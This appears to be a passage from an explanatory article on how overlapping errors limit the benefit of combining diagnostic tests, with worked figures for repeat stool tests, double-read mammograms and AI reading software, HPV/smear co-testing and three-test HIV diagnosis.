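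The largest study of repeated FITs covered 28,622 patients in north-west England. *Novel Technologies for Gastrointestinal Cancer Detection* gives the sensitivity of repeated testing in that study as 97.8% under the either-positive rule and 91.5% under the both-positive rule. These two figures are enough to estimate the overlap, because their sum equals the sum of the two tests' individual sensitivities. On average, each test found just under 95% of the cancers and missed a little over 5%, and both tests missed the same 2.2%.

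| | Patients with cancer | Share of one test's misses that the other caught | Phi, patients with cancer | Phi, patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 10 | 0 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| South-east Scotland | 88 | 3 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| North-west England | about 300 | about 59% | 0.38 | 0.60 |

(The phi values for Scotland and north-west England follow from the published figures. Those for north-west England treat the two tests as equally accurate.)

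A second FIT therefore probably catches about half of the cancers that the first one misses, whereas it would catch about nine in ten if the two tests were independent. The systematic review *Repeat Faecal Immunochemical Testing for Colorectal Cancer Detection* (Gerrard, Garau and colleagues, 2024) fits this estimate. It found five studies in which the first test missed any cancers at the usual threshold. In four of them, the second test found at least half of the missed cancers. In the fifth, it found none of the four missed cancers.

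The Scottish team suspects that the two tests disagree because bowel tumours bleed intermittently, which would explain why a repeat test finds some cancers that the first missed. Some cancers may also be persistently hard to detect. In an earlier group of patients who took only one test, the FIT missed 11 of 69 cancers. All 11 patients were over 70, and eight had a tumour on the right side of the bowel. Eight were anaemic, compared with only about a quarter of all patients in the group. If such tumours regularly release too little blood for the test to detect, another stool sample will not help much.

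### Two people reading one mammogram

A repeat stool test uses a new sample, but two radiologists reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, examine the same image. To learn what both missed, researchers count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

A Dutch programme used a pure either-positive rule. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and a woman went for further tests if either wanted them. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 of these examinations for two years. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found another 82 and raised 530 more false alarms, between six and seven for each extra cancer. Both radiologists missed another 168 cancers, of which 162 emerged as interval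 cancers. The other six were found because the technicians who took the images had spotted something.

The first reader thus missed 250 cancers, and the second caught 82 of them, about a third. Assuming the second reader also had an overall sensitivity of 71%, it would have caught about 178 if the two readers' errors had been independent. Under the same assumption about sensitivity, phi is 0.54.

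Norway's figures are similar. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, examined the screening records of 487,118 women. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 23% of these one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. Another 911 women developed interval cancers, 735 of them after both radiologists had given a normal score. From these counts, a second reader catches a little over a third of the cancers the first misses, and phi is about 0.5.

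Much of this overlap may come from interval cancers that no reader could have found, because they were too small to see at the time of screening or had not yet formed. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis could see 20% to 25% of the interval cancers when they looked at the old images again. If a quarter of the Dutch interval cancers were visible, the second reader caught 64% of the visible cancers that the first had missed, and phi falls to 0.23.

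So the correlation depends on whether the invisible cancers count as cases. Including them makes it possible to estimate how much a second reader lowers a woman's risk of a missed cancer. When they are left out, the correlation shows that two radiologists have only a moderate tendency to overlook the same visible signs. An invisible cancer is the hardest possible case, and only a different kind of test could find it.

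The choice of second reader also matters. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and those two found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

### Consensus and arbitration

In most programmes, if only one of the two readers finds a mammogram suspicious, it goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If neither reader finds anything suspicious, she is clear. The either-positive rule therefore determines only who gets another look. When a third reader settles every disagreement alone, the procedure amounts to a majority vote, because a recall requires two suspicious readers out of three.

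Arbitration can remove the extra false alarms and still keep much of the gain in detection. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of results for 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 38,295 women, and recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the number to 49,857. After arbitration it was 32,863. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. In the Danish data in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%, while double reading with arbitration reached 73.9% and 97.9%.

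Arbitration works partly because it deals with a small group in which cancer is fairly common. In the Dutch programme, which had no arbitration, 13% of the women whom only the second reader recalled had cancer, compared with less than 1% of all women screened.

But arbitration also rejects some correct suspicions. In Norway the two readers discuss every mammogram that either of them finds suspicious and call in a third if they cannot agree. They dismissed 30,242 examinations that a plain either-positive rule would have sent for further tests, and 117 of the women, about one in 258, developed an interval cancer within two years. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both readers had scored as normal. Recalling them all would not necessarily have found the 117 cancers, since another 59 women developed an interval cancer after a recall that had found nothing.

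The cancers that only a second reader finds also tend to be less dangerous. In the English data, more of them were still confined to the milk ducts, and the invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for other invasive cancers. Coolen and colleagues point out that some such cancers would never have harmed the patient. Counting the extra cancers may therefore overstate the second reader's benefit.

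Readers can also agree more because they see each other's verdicts. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women at English centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. Among women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% of the time when it was hidden. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, hiding the decision made no difference to agreement. Cases that both readers want to recall usually skip arbitration, so the extra agreement weakens the check on false alarms. Centres that hid the decision recalled fewer women, but their first readers also recalled fewer, which hiding the decision cannot explain.

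### Software as one of the readers

A computer program analyzes the same image as the radiologist, but it might make different mistakes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the best-known trial of such software, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the others. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

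| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and 1.5% of women without cancer had false positives in both groups. The gain appeared for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the milk ducts. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not establish a reduction.

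Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Screening with AI support therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so some in the control group had probably not been detected by the end of the follow-up. These may include cancers that grow slowly and cancers that would never cause harm.

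The trial provides little evidence on whether software and radiologists miss different cancers, because it compared two ways of working in two groups of women. Nobody recorded separate assessments of the same mammogram by the software and an unaided radiologist, so we can't count the cancers both would have missed. The software may have flagged cancers that radiologists overlook. It may also have made radiologists look harder at high-scoring images, or directed second readings to the cases that most needed them. The result does make it unlikely that the software misses everything a radiologist misses, because replacing most of the second readings with software should then have lowered sensitivity.

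Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to an answer. In this trial, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and a program read the same mammograms. The radiologists did not see the program's results, and the program could send a case to the consensus discussion by itself. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the program plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than the two radiologists did, and the program alone found 2% fewer. Software therefore seems to be at least as good a partner for a radiologist as another radiologist. But these figures leave out cancers that all three missed.

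Interval cancers help to fill that gap. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, software gave its top score to 92.7% of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of 305 interval cancers, which the screening programme had missed. About 9% of women without cancer also got the top score. Across these cancers, phi between the software and the radiologists' joint verdict is 0.56, close to the figure for two radiologists. Cancers that are invisible on the mammogram inflate both figures.

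False alarms seem to overlap less. In a Norwegian simulation, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, the software flagged 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist. Two radiologists together flagged 8.8%, but one radiologist and the software together flagged 10.4%. The radiologist and the software must therefore have both flagged only about 1.2% of examinations, compared with 2.8% for two radiologists. Most flagged women do not have cancer, so pairing a radiologist with the software sends more false alarms to the consensus discussion.

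Radiologists also change their readings when they see the software's result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had previously found. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so they had become more cautious about recalling women. The proportion of cancers was far higher than in real screening, which may have affected how they read.

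Better software does not necessarily find more of the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian mammograms to compare the version from the Swedish trial of AI support with a newer one. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but went from 45.0% to 44.5% among interval cancers.

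## Two different tests read in parallel: HPV testing and the cervical smear

Cervical cancer screening can combine an HPV test, which detects a virus, with a smear, which detects abnormal cells. Because the tests detect different things, each may be more likely to catch cases the other misses than if they were two radiologists looking for the same signs in the same mammogram.

### What each test detects

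Nearly all cervical cancers start with a lasting infection by human papillomavirus (HPV). About a dozen types of the virus carry a high risk of cancer. Most infections clear up without treatment, but a lasting one can make cells of the cervix abnormal. Doctors grade these changes from CIN1 to CIN3. The two higher grades count as precancer, which can be treated before it becomes cancer.

An HPV test looks for the virus's genetic material. Most versions detect its DNA, and some detect the RNA that the virus makes when its genes are active. For a smear, also called a Pap test or cytology, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory examines them under a microscope.

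The two tests can fail for unrelated reasons. *Cytology–Biopsy Concordance in High-Risk Human Papillomavirus–Positive Women with Abnormal Cytology Findings* attributes errors in smears to poor sampling, faulty preparation and differences in human judgement. An HPV test can fail because the amount of virus is below its threshold or the tumour contains no HPV that the test can detect. *Comparison of Cervical Cancer Screening Results Among 256,648 Women* (Blatt, Kennedy and colleagues, 2015) cites a worldwide analysis that found HPV DNA in only 428 of 682 cervical adenocarcinomas, the cancers that arise in gland cells.

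Other causes of failure affect both tests. If the clinician's brush misses the abnormal area, both samples may be poor. A small lesion may shed few abnormal cells and little virus. Neither test can find a lesion that hasn't formed yet.

Co-testing means doing both tests at the same visit and following up if either is positive. Follow-up may be an earlier repeat test or a colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument and can take a biopsy. MDedge, a medical news site, describes the rules at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health-care provider. Women with a clearly abnormal smear went to colposcopy. Those with a positive HPV test and a normal smear, or a negative HPV test and an equivocal smear, came back after a year.

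### What the smear added at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser began routine co-testing in 2003, and its records are the main evidence on what the smear adds. *Cervical cancer risk for women undergoing concurrent testing for human papillomavirus* (Katki et al., 2011) followed 331,818 women aged 30 and over who had their first co-test between 2003 and 2005. The table gives the number of women with each pair of results and their estimated five-year risk of CIN3 or cancer.

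| | Smear abnormal | Smear normal |
|---|---|---|
| HPV positive | 4,549 women, risk 12.1% | 12,208 women, risk 5.9% |
| HPV negative | 8,092 women, risk 0.86% | 306,969 women, risk 0.16% |

Among HPV-negative women, an abnormal smear raised the risk about fivefold, but the risk was still under 1%. Women with a positive HPV test and a normal smear had almost seven times that risk.

Adding the smear increased the number of women with a positive result by nearly half, from 16,757 to 24,849. About 6,500 of the additional women had only an equivocal smear, which under Kaiser's rules meant a repeat test after a year. The other 1,600 or so had more serious abnormalities and qualified for colposcopy.

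The smear found few additional cancers. The annual cancer rate was 3.8 per 100,000 among HPV-negative women and 3.2 among those negative on both tests. In this group, that is about 12 cancers a year after a negative HPV test, roughly 10 of them in women whose smear was also normal.

Schiffman and colleagues later worked backwards from diagnoses, using records of 1.2 million women. Harris (2017), in *Cotesting Unlikely to Detect More Cervical Cancers Than HPV Testing Alone*, reports their results for the co-tests that preceded 623 cancers and 5,369 precancers:

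| | Before a cancer diagnosis | Before a precancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| HPV test positive | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Smear abnormal | 59.1% | 61.9% |
| HPV test negative, smear abnormal | 5.9% | 3.5% |

Of the co-tests before a cancer, 23.3% had a negative HPV test, and 5.9% had a negative HPV test but an abnormal smear. The smear therefore caught about a quarter of the cancers that the HPV test missed (5.9 ÷ 23.3), compared with 59% of cancers overall. For precancers, it caught about 22% of the HPV test's misses, compared with 62% overall. Phi between the two tests' misses is a little under 0.4 in both cases.

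Schiffman and colleagues estimated that adding the smear led to earlier detection of at most five cancers per million women per year. The additional cancers were also more likely to have spread already, which limits the benefit of finding them.

### Few misses left, or shared misses

A second test can add little because the first test leaves few cases to find, or because it misses the same cases as the first test. The number of extra cases depends on both:

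extra share of cases found = first test's miss rate × share of those misses that the second test catches

If the first test misses 2% of cases, even a perfect second test can raise sensitivity by only 2 percentage points. If the first test misses 23%, a second test could add much more, so a small gain means that it misses most of the same cases, and a better-chosen second test can catch more of them.

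For cancers at Kaiser, shared misses account for most of the shortfall. If the two tests' errors were independent, the smear would have found another 13.8 cancers in every 100, but it found 5.9.

Much of the overlap depends on when women took the tests. In the last year before a cancer diagnosis, 89.2% of HPV tests were positive and 86.3% of smears were abnormal. For co-tests taken earlier, the figures were 62.8% and 28.7%, so early co-tests were hard cases for both tests, especially the smear. They made up a little under half of the total, and the earlier formula for easy and hard cases therefore gives a covariance of 0.038 from timing alone, about half of the 0.079 in the Kaiser cancer data. Some of the women tested early probably had nothing to detect at the time, much like the women whose breast cancers were invisible at screening.

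Gottschlich, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a complete cross-tabulation in *HPV, Cytology, and Cotest Cervical Cancer Screening and the Risk of Precancer*. They followed 8,078 women in British Columbia for up to ten years after a co-test at the end of a clinical trial. Doctors referred every woman with an abnormal result on either test for colposcopy. By the end of follow-up, 100 women had been diagnosed with CIN2 or worse.

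| | CIN2 or worse | No such diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| HPV positive, smear abnormal | 44 | 96 |
| HPV positive, smear normal | 38 | 266 |
| HPV negative, smear abnormal | 3 | 66 |
| HPV negative, smear normal | 15 | 7,550 |

The HPV test missed 18 of the 100 cases, and the smear caught 3 of those 18, or 17%. The smear caught 54% of the 82 cases that the HPV test found. Because there were only 18 misses, the 95% interval for the 17% is wide, from about 4% to 41%, but all of it is below the smear's overall sensitivity of 47%.

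The false alarms overlapped too. The smear added 66 to the HPV test's 362, fewer than the 155 or so expected if the two tests' false alarms were independent. That is still 22 additional false alarms for each extra case found, compared with between four and five per case for the HPV test alone.

Within three years of the co-test, however, the published risks imply more than 60 cases among HPV-positive women and only about four among HPV-negative women. Roughly half of those four cases were in women with an abnormal smear. The HPV test therefore missed very few cases that doctors could soon confirm, and four are too few to tell whether the smear tended to miss the same cases. Most of the cases that both tests missed were found later, and many may have developed after the co-test.

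Both explanations therefore apply to co-testing, but over different periods. For precancer that is already present, the smear's added benefit is limited mainly because a good HPV test misses few cases. Over the years until the next screening, the HPV test misses more cases, but the smear misses most of them too.

### Where the smear adds more

The smear adds much more when the HPV test covers fewer types of the virus. *Cervical Cytology and HPV16/18/45 mRNA Co-Testing Improve Risk Stratification* (Richardsen, 2026) analysed 116,217 co-tests from northern Norway that used an RNA test for only three HPV types. The published risks imply that this test found about 62% of cases of CIN3 or worse, and that the smear found about two thirds of the cases it missed.

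That is close to the smear's overall sensitivity of about 78%, so the misses were nearly independent. This is probably because the test does not detect any other type of the virus. A woman infected with one of those types tests negative, but her cells can look just as abnormal. Some of the apparent gain may come from incomplete checking, because women with an abnormal result are more likely to have a biopsy.

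Incomplete checking is a bigger problem in the study that defenders of co-testing cite most. Blatt and colleagues used records from Quest Diagnostics, an American laboratory company that performs both tests and employed most of the study's authors. The HPV test missed 98 of 526 cancers, and the smear was abnormal in 69 (70%) of those 98. The HPV test missed 245 of 4,090 cases of CIN3 or worse, and the smear was abnormal in 195 (80%) of those 245.

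But the study included only women who had a biopsy within a year of the co-test. Women with two negative results rarely have a biopsy, so many cases that both tests missed are absent from the data. Only 11% of the women in the study had been negative on both tests, compared with 93% at Kaiser. The catch rates of 70% and 80% are therefore probably too high. The Kaiser rates may understate how often the tests catch disease that is present when the test is done, since they count early co-tests as misses.

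| | HPV test's misses per 100 cases | Smear's overall sensitivity | Share of HPV test's misses that the smear caught | Extra cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, cancer | 23 | 59% | 25% | 6 |
| Kaiser, precancer | 16 | 62% | 22% | 4 |
| British Columbia, CIN2 or worse | 18 | 47% | 17% | 3 |
| Northern Norway, CIN3 or worse | about 38 | about 78% | about 67% | about 25 |
| Quest, cancer | 19 | 86% | 70% | 13 |
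| Quest, CIN3 or worse | 6 | 91% | 80% | 5 |

In the last row, the smear caught four fifths of the cases the HPV test missed, but this added only 5 cases per 100 because the HPV test had missed so few.

The number of women who benefit from co-testing also depends on how common the disease is. Das, Wentzensen and colleagues (2024), in *Primary human papillomavirus testing vs cotesting*, compared four American populations. Among women who had rarely or never been screened, co-testing immediately found 71 more cases of CIN3 or cancer per 100,000 than HPV testing alone. Among Kaiser members with earlier negative HPV results, it found 4 more. The gain was roughly 5% to 6% of all cases in both groups, but the second group had far fewer cases. Co-testing required more colposcopies in all four populations.

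Assuming independence overstates the benefit here too. In *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, the HPV test has a sensitivity of 89.9% and the smear 75.5%. Co-testing finds 19.5 of about 20 cases per 1,000 women, as two independent tests would, which is 1.5 more than the HPV test finds alone. If the smear caught only a quarter of the cases the HPV test missed, as it did for cancers at Kaiser, the gain would be 0.5 cases per 1,000.

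### Current guidance and the case for co-testing

Most recent guidance favours HPV testing alone. According to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *American Cancer Society Updates Cervical Cancer Screening Guidelines* (2025), the American Cancer Society's preferred option in its December 2025 guideline is for women to have an HPV test every five years from age 25. Where HPV testing alone is unavailable, they can have co-testing every five years or a smear every three.

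In January 2026, the US Health Resources and Services Administration recommended either HPV testing or co-testing every five years for women aged 30 to 65, according to AACR's *Updated Guidelines Can Help Make Cervical Cancer Screening and HPV Vaccination More Convenient*. In July, the Women's Preventive Services Initiative, which advises on preventive care for American women, recommended HPV testing every five years and reserved strategies that use the smear for limited situations, according to epocrates' *Self-collected HPV testing enters mainstream in updated cervical screening guidance* (2026). The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed this advice. *Cervical Cancer Screening Programs in Europe* reports that European guidelines advise against co-testing at any age. Under these guidelines, the smear is used mainly to decide which HPV-positive women need a colposcopy.

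The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel, preferred HPV testing alone in its draft of December 2024 but kept co-testing as an alternative. USPSTF's *Cervical Cancer* (2024) compares the two using four computer models, because no study had compared them directly. HPV testing alone from age 30 gained 152 to 193 years of life per 1,000 women and led to 449 to 1,209 colposcopies. Co-testing gained 153 to 195 years and led to 765 to 1,480 colposcopies.

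Defenders of co-testing put more weight on the cancers that an HPV test misses. Blatt and colleagues estimated that HPV testing alone could miss nearly 2,400 cancers a year in the United States, but that number includes cancers that the smear would also miss. In their own data the smear caught 70% of the HPV test's misses, so adding it would catch about 1,600 of those cancers. The 2,400 estimate also assumes that every woman who develops the disease had been screened, whereas most cases occur in women who were not adequately screened, diagnosed or treated.

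A larger analysis of Quest's records, covering 13.6 million women, supports their concern about the HPV test's sensitivity. HealthDay's *Pap HPV Cotesting Better for Cervical Cancer Screening in Over 30s* reports that in the year before a cancer diagnosis, 85.1% of women had an abnormal smear and 77.5% had a positive HPV test. At Kaiser the HPV test did slightly better than the smear, so part of the dispute is about how well HPV tests perform outside a single, well-organised health system.

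*Retrospective Analysis of Human Papillomavirus Genotyping and Cytology (Pap Smears)* reports that the American Society of Cytopathology, which represents specialists in examining cells, still recommends co-testing. The study comes from an Oregon hospital where about 70% of screening used co-tests. It argues that evidence on HPV testing alone is limited in countries like the United States, with low vaccination rates and no public health-care system. A second test at the same visit is more valuable if a woman may not return for the next visit.

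Gottschlich and colleagues answer that smears cost more, can delay results and depend on laboratory specialists who are in short supply. Women can also collect their own sample for an HPV test, which may matter more for those who rarely attend screening. In 40 of the 42 trials the USPSTF reviewed, offering self-collection increased the share of women screened.

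## Tests in series: confirming an HIV diagnosis

In cervical co-testing, one positive result out of two is enough to lead to follow-up. HIV programmes instead extend the both-positive rule to three tests, run in sequence, and diagnose a person only if all three are positive. They do this because a wrong diagnosis can put a healthy person on drugs for life.

### The three-test strategy

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends the same strategy for every country. Clinics in poorer countries mostly carry it out with rapid tests, which detect antibodies to HIV in a small blood sample. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) gives these steps for everyone over 18 months old:

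1. Everybody takes the first test. If it is negative, the clinic reports the person as HIV-negative and testing stops.
2. Anyone positive on the first test takes a second test, made by a different method or manufacturer.
3. Anyone positive on both takes a third. Three positive results give a diagnosis of HIV. If the third test is negative, the result is inconclusive and the person comes back in 14 days.
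4. If the first test is positive and the second negative, the clinic repeats the first test. A negative repeat means HIV-negative, and a positive one means inconclusive, again with a return visit after 14 days.

If the return visit is inconclusive too, the clinic reports the person as HIV-negative.

The first test must rarely miss an infection, because a negative result ends the process. WHO asks for a sensitivity of at least 99% and accepts a specificity as low as 98%. The second and third tests are used to remove the first test's false positives, so their specificity must be at least 99%.

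### Why one positive result is not enough

Suppose that 1% of the people tested have HIV and that the test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 10,000 people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are infected and 99 of the 9,900 who are not, so half of its positive results are wrong. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* points out that about half would still be wrong even if the test never missed an infection.

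A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, leaves 98 infected people and one uninfected person. That meets WHO's standard, which is that at least 99% of diagnoses should be correct. But the margin is thin, and it disappears if the tests are slightly less specific. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) gives results from a model that compares two and three positive tests:

| Share of tested people who have HIV | Wrong diagnoses per 100,000 tested, two tests | Correct share of diagnoses, two tests | Correct share of diagnoses, three tests |
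|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 91.2% | 99.8% |

The number of wrong diagnoses barely changes from row to row, but their share grows because there are fewer infected people to find. Requiring a third positive result cuts wrong diagnoses to about one per 100,000 people in every row. At 1% prevalence, this raises the cost of testing by less than half a percent, because only about 1,000 of the 100,000 people reach the third test.

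Until 2019, WHO recommended requiring two positive tests to diagnose HIV in countries where more than 5% of people had it, and three elsewhere. It dropped the distinction because testing programmes had already found most people with HIV. Malawi's government expected 8.4% of adults to have HIV in 2025, but only 1.5% of those tested to be positive. At that rate, 97% of diagnoses based on two positive tests would have been correct. Malawi switched to three tests, and its health ministry calculated that the change prevented at least 371 wrong diagnoses in selected facilities in 2023.

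### When two tests are wrong about the same person

The third test works so well in the model because the model assumes the tests' errors are independent, but real HIV tests can share a cause of error. A rapid test contains pieces of viral protein, called antigens, to which antibodies against HIV bind. Antibodies made for other reasons sometimes bind to them too, for example in people with sleeping sickness, dengue or visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease). *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* identifies this cross-reaction as the main reason two tests are wrong together. Manufacturers also sell one another's tests under new names or use the same antigen preparations, so two products may be more alike than their labels suggest. WHO calls overlapping false positives shared false reactivity.

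Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa*, looked for such errors at six testing sites in Guinea, Uganda, Kenya, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They sent blood samples from 2,786 people to a reference laboratory in Antwerp and compared its findings with the sites' diagnoses. The sites had misdiagnosed 24 people, including 16 who received false positives. For 15 of those 16, the first two tests had both been positive.

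Eight of the false positives came from Douala in Cameroon, where two positive tests were enough for a diagnosis. The researchers traced all eight people and took new blood between four weeks and three months later. Six were again positive on both tests, and the reference laboratory again found no HIV. WHO advises clinics to retest everyone with the same set of tests before treatment starts, which catches swapped samples and clerical mistakes. Retesting would probably not have helped most of the people in Douala, because their new blood samples gave the same false positives.

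*Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017) measured the overlap between the products' errors by running eight rapid tests on samples from the same sites, including 1,474 from people without HIV. Determine, the usual first test in Africa, was wrongly positive on 124 of these. The table shows how the other seven would have done as a second test. The column for independent errors is calculated from the published counts.

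| Second test | Its false positives | Shared with Determine if errors were independent | Actually shared with Determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stat-Pak | 10 | 0.8 | 6 |
| SD Bioline | 43 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Uni-Gold | 39 | 3.3 | 11 |
| First Response | 142 | 11.9 | 23 |
| Genie Fast | 102 | 8.6 | 26 |
| Insti | 151 | 12.7 | 29 |
| Vikia | 61 | 5.1 | 46 |

All seven tests shared more false positives with Determine than they would have if their errors were independent, and Vikia shared nine times as many. Among uninfected people, phi between Determine and Vikia is 0.50, and the maximum possible given their false positive rates is 0.69. Vikia had fewer than half as many false positives as First Response but confirmed twice as many of Determine's false positives, so a buyer who compared only the specificities of the two would have picked the worse second test.

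These samples over-represent people whose tests at the clinic had disagreed, so the counts overstate how often each product errs in ordinary use. This bias should matter less when comparing Vikia with First Response, because none of the clinics used either product.

Among the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have HIV, the first test gives 99 false positives. If a second test repeats 37% of them, as Vikia did with Determine, 37 remain instead of the one expected if the tests' errors were independent, and only 73% of the people positive on both tests are infected. A third test with independent errors raises that share to 99.6%. If the third test also repeats 37% of the remaining false positives, the share is 88%, well short of WHO's standard.

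Kosack and colleagues also simulated whole testing sequences that began with Determine. When two positive results were enough for a diagnosis, between 75.8% and 100% of diagnoses were correct, depending on the site and the products. The lowest values came from two sites where most of the available tests had specificities below 98%. Low specificity alone does not explain these values, because even at 8% prevalence, the lowest at any site, two positive results from tests with 96% specificity and independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. Requiring three positive results raised the range to 98.7% to 100%.

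### Choosing tests that err on different people

WHO tells countries to choose three products that are as unlikely as possible to give false reactive results on the same samples, and to check the combination on local blood samples before buying it for the whole country. In this verification study, a laboratory runs the candidate tests on samples from people without HIV and records which samples are reactive on more than one test.

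Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays*, pooled verification studies from 14 countries, covering 22 rapid tests. Sixteen of the tests were wrongly positive on fewer than 1% of samples, but results varied a lot between countries. One test's false-positive rate was 0.5% in one country and 7.5% in another. At least eight countries found a pair of tests that were wrong on the same sample, and three pairs that shared errors in Mali did not share them in Zambia. Accrombessi and colleagues conclude that countries cannot rely on each other's results. Of the 12 countries that already used rapid tests, 11 changed at least one product after their verification studies.

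Some of this variation may be chance, because the studies are small, typically about 230 samples. If two tests are never wrong together in 230 samples, their true rate of shared false positives could still be as high as 1.3%. Yet at 1% prevalence, a shared rate of 0.1% would make about one in eleven double positives wrong. In Cameroon, *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests* used 100 samples and rated four products "excellent" because they had no false positives. A verification study can identify a bad pair like Determine and Vikia, but it is too small to prove that a pair is good enough without a third test.

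Many countries have instead used the third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. This is a majority vote, as when a third radiologist settles a disagreement over a mammogram. WHO advises against it. Most people with conflicting HIV results are uninfected (91 of 99 in the African study), and interfering antibodies react unpredictably with different products, so the third result can be close to random. WHO cites a study from Uganda in which 123 of 129 false positives came from a tiebreaker. At the six African sites, only one of 16 false positives did, although three of the sites used tiebreakers. The first two tests there were usually both falsely positive, so no tiebreaker was run.

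### The infections that the first test misses

Each additional positive result required for a diagnosis makes it more likely that an infected person will be missed. If three independent tests each detect 99% of infections, all three will be positive in only about 97% of infected people. A rule that required three positive results and counted anything else as negative would therefore miss about 30 of every 1,000 infected people. WHO's strategy reduces these false negatives by repeating the first test and classifying some results as inconclusive. In WHO's model, 978 of every 1,000 infected people are diagnosed at the first visit, about 10 get an inconclusive result and 12 get a false negative.

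Ten of those 12 tested negative on the first test and never took the later ones, so making the later tests more accurate would not have helped them. Self-testing can add another such step, because WHO allows people to test themselves first and go to a clinic only if the result is positive. A false negative at home then also ends the process, but self-testing may reach people who would not have gone to a clinic.

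The losses can be much larger in practice than in the model. At the site in Arua, Uganda, Kosack and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 89.5% (confidence interval 76.2% to 95.8%). Four infected people in the study had tested negative on Determine, and the clinic had done no further tests. Because the study included fewer than one in ten of the people the clinic had found negative, each of the four represents roughly ten others. When staff later repeated Determine on stored samples from the four, every result was positive. Kosack and colleagues suspect that someone had done or read the original test incorrectly, although the type of sample may also have mattered, since the clinic used finger-prick blood and the stored samples were plasma.

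A second test for everybody might have caught these four, but it could also have missed them. In Homa Bay, Kenya, three infected people tested negative on both Determine and Uni-Gold. Stored samples from two of them later tested positive on both, so the original error probably came from something the tests had in common, such as how staff collected the blood or ran the tests. Both tests also miss very recent infections, because no antibody test can detect an infection until the body has made antibodies. A person infected that recently needs another test later, rather than a second one on the same day.

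### Which rule suits which error

The either-positive rule suits situations in which a missed case does the most harm, and the both-positive rule suits those in which a false alarm does. How many of each error a rule trades for the other also matters. Compared with using one test alone, the both-positive rule is worthwhile if:

false alarms avoided × harm of a false alarm > cases lost × harm of a missed case

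The either-positive rule is worthwhile if:

extra cases found × harm of a missed case > extra false alarms × harm of a false alarm

For the two independent HIV tests at 1% prevalence, the both-positive rule avoids 99 false diagnoses for each extra infection it misses. A single test would therefore be the better choice only if missing an infection were more than 99 times as bad as a false diagnosis. A missed infection is serious, since the person goes without treatment and may infect others, but they can test again later, whereas a false diagnosis is hard to correct once treatment has begun. If the second test repeats 37% of the first one's false alarms, the rule avoids only 63 false diagnoses per extra missed infection.

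A false alarm does less harm when it only leads to another examination, as in cervical and breast screening. For suspected tuberculosis, Pokharel and colleagues describe two tests run in sequence, where a positive result on either counts as positive. Patients whose sputum looks clear under the microscope then take a more sensitive genetic test.

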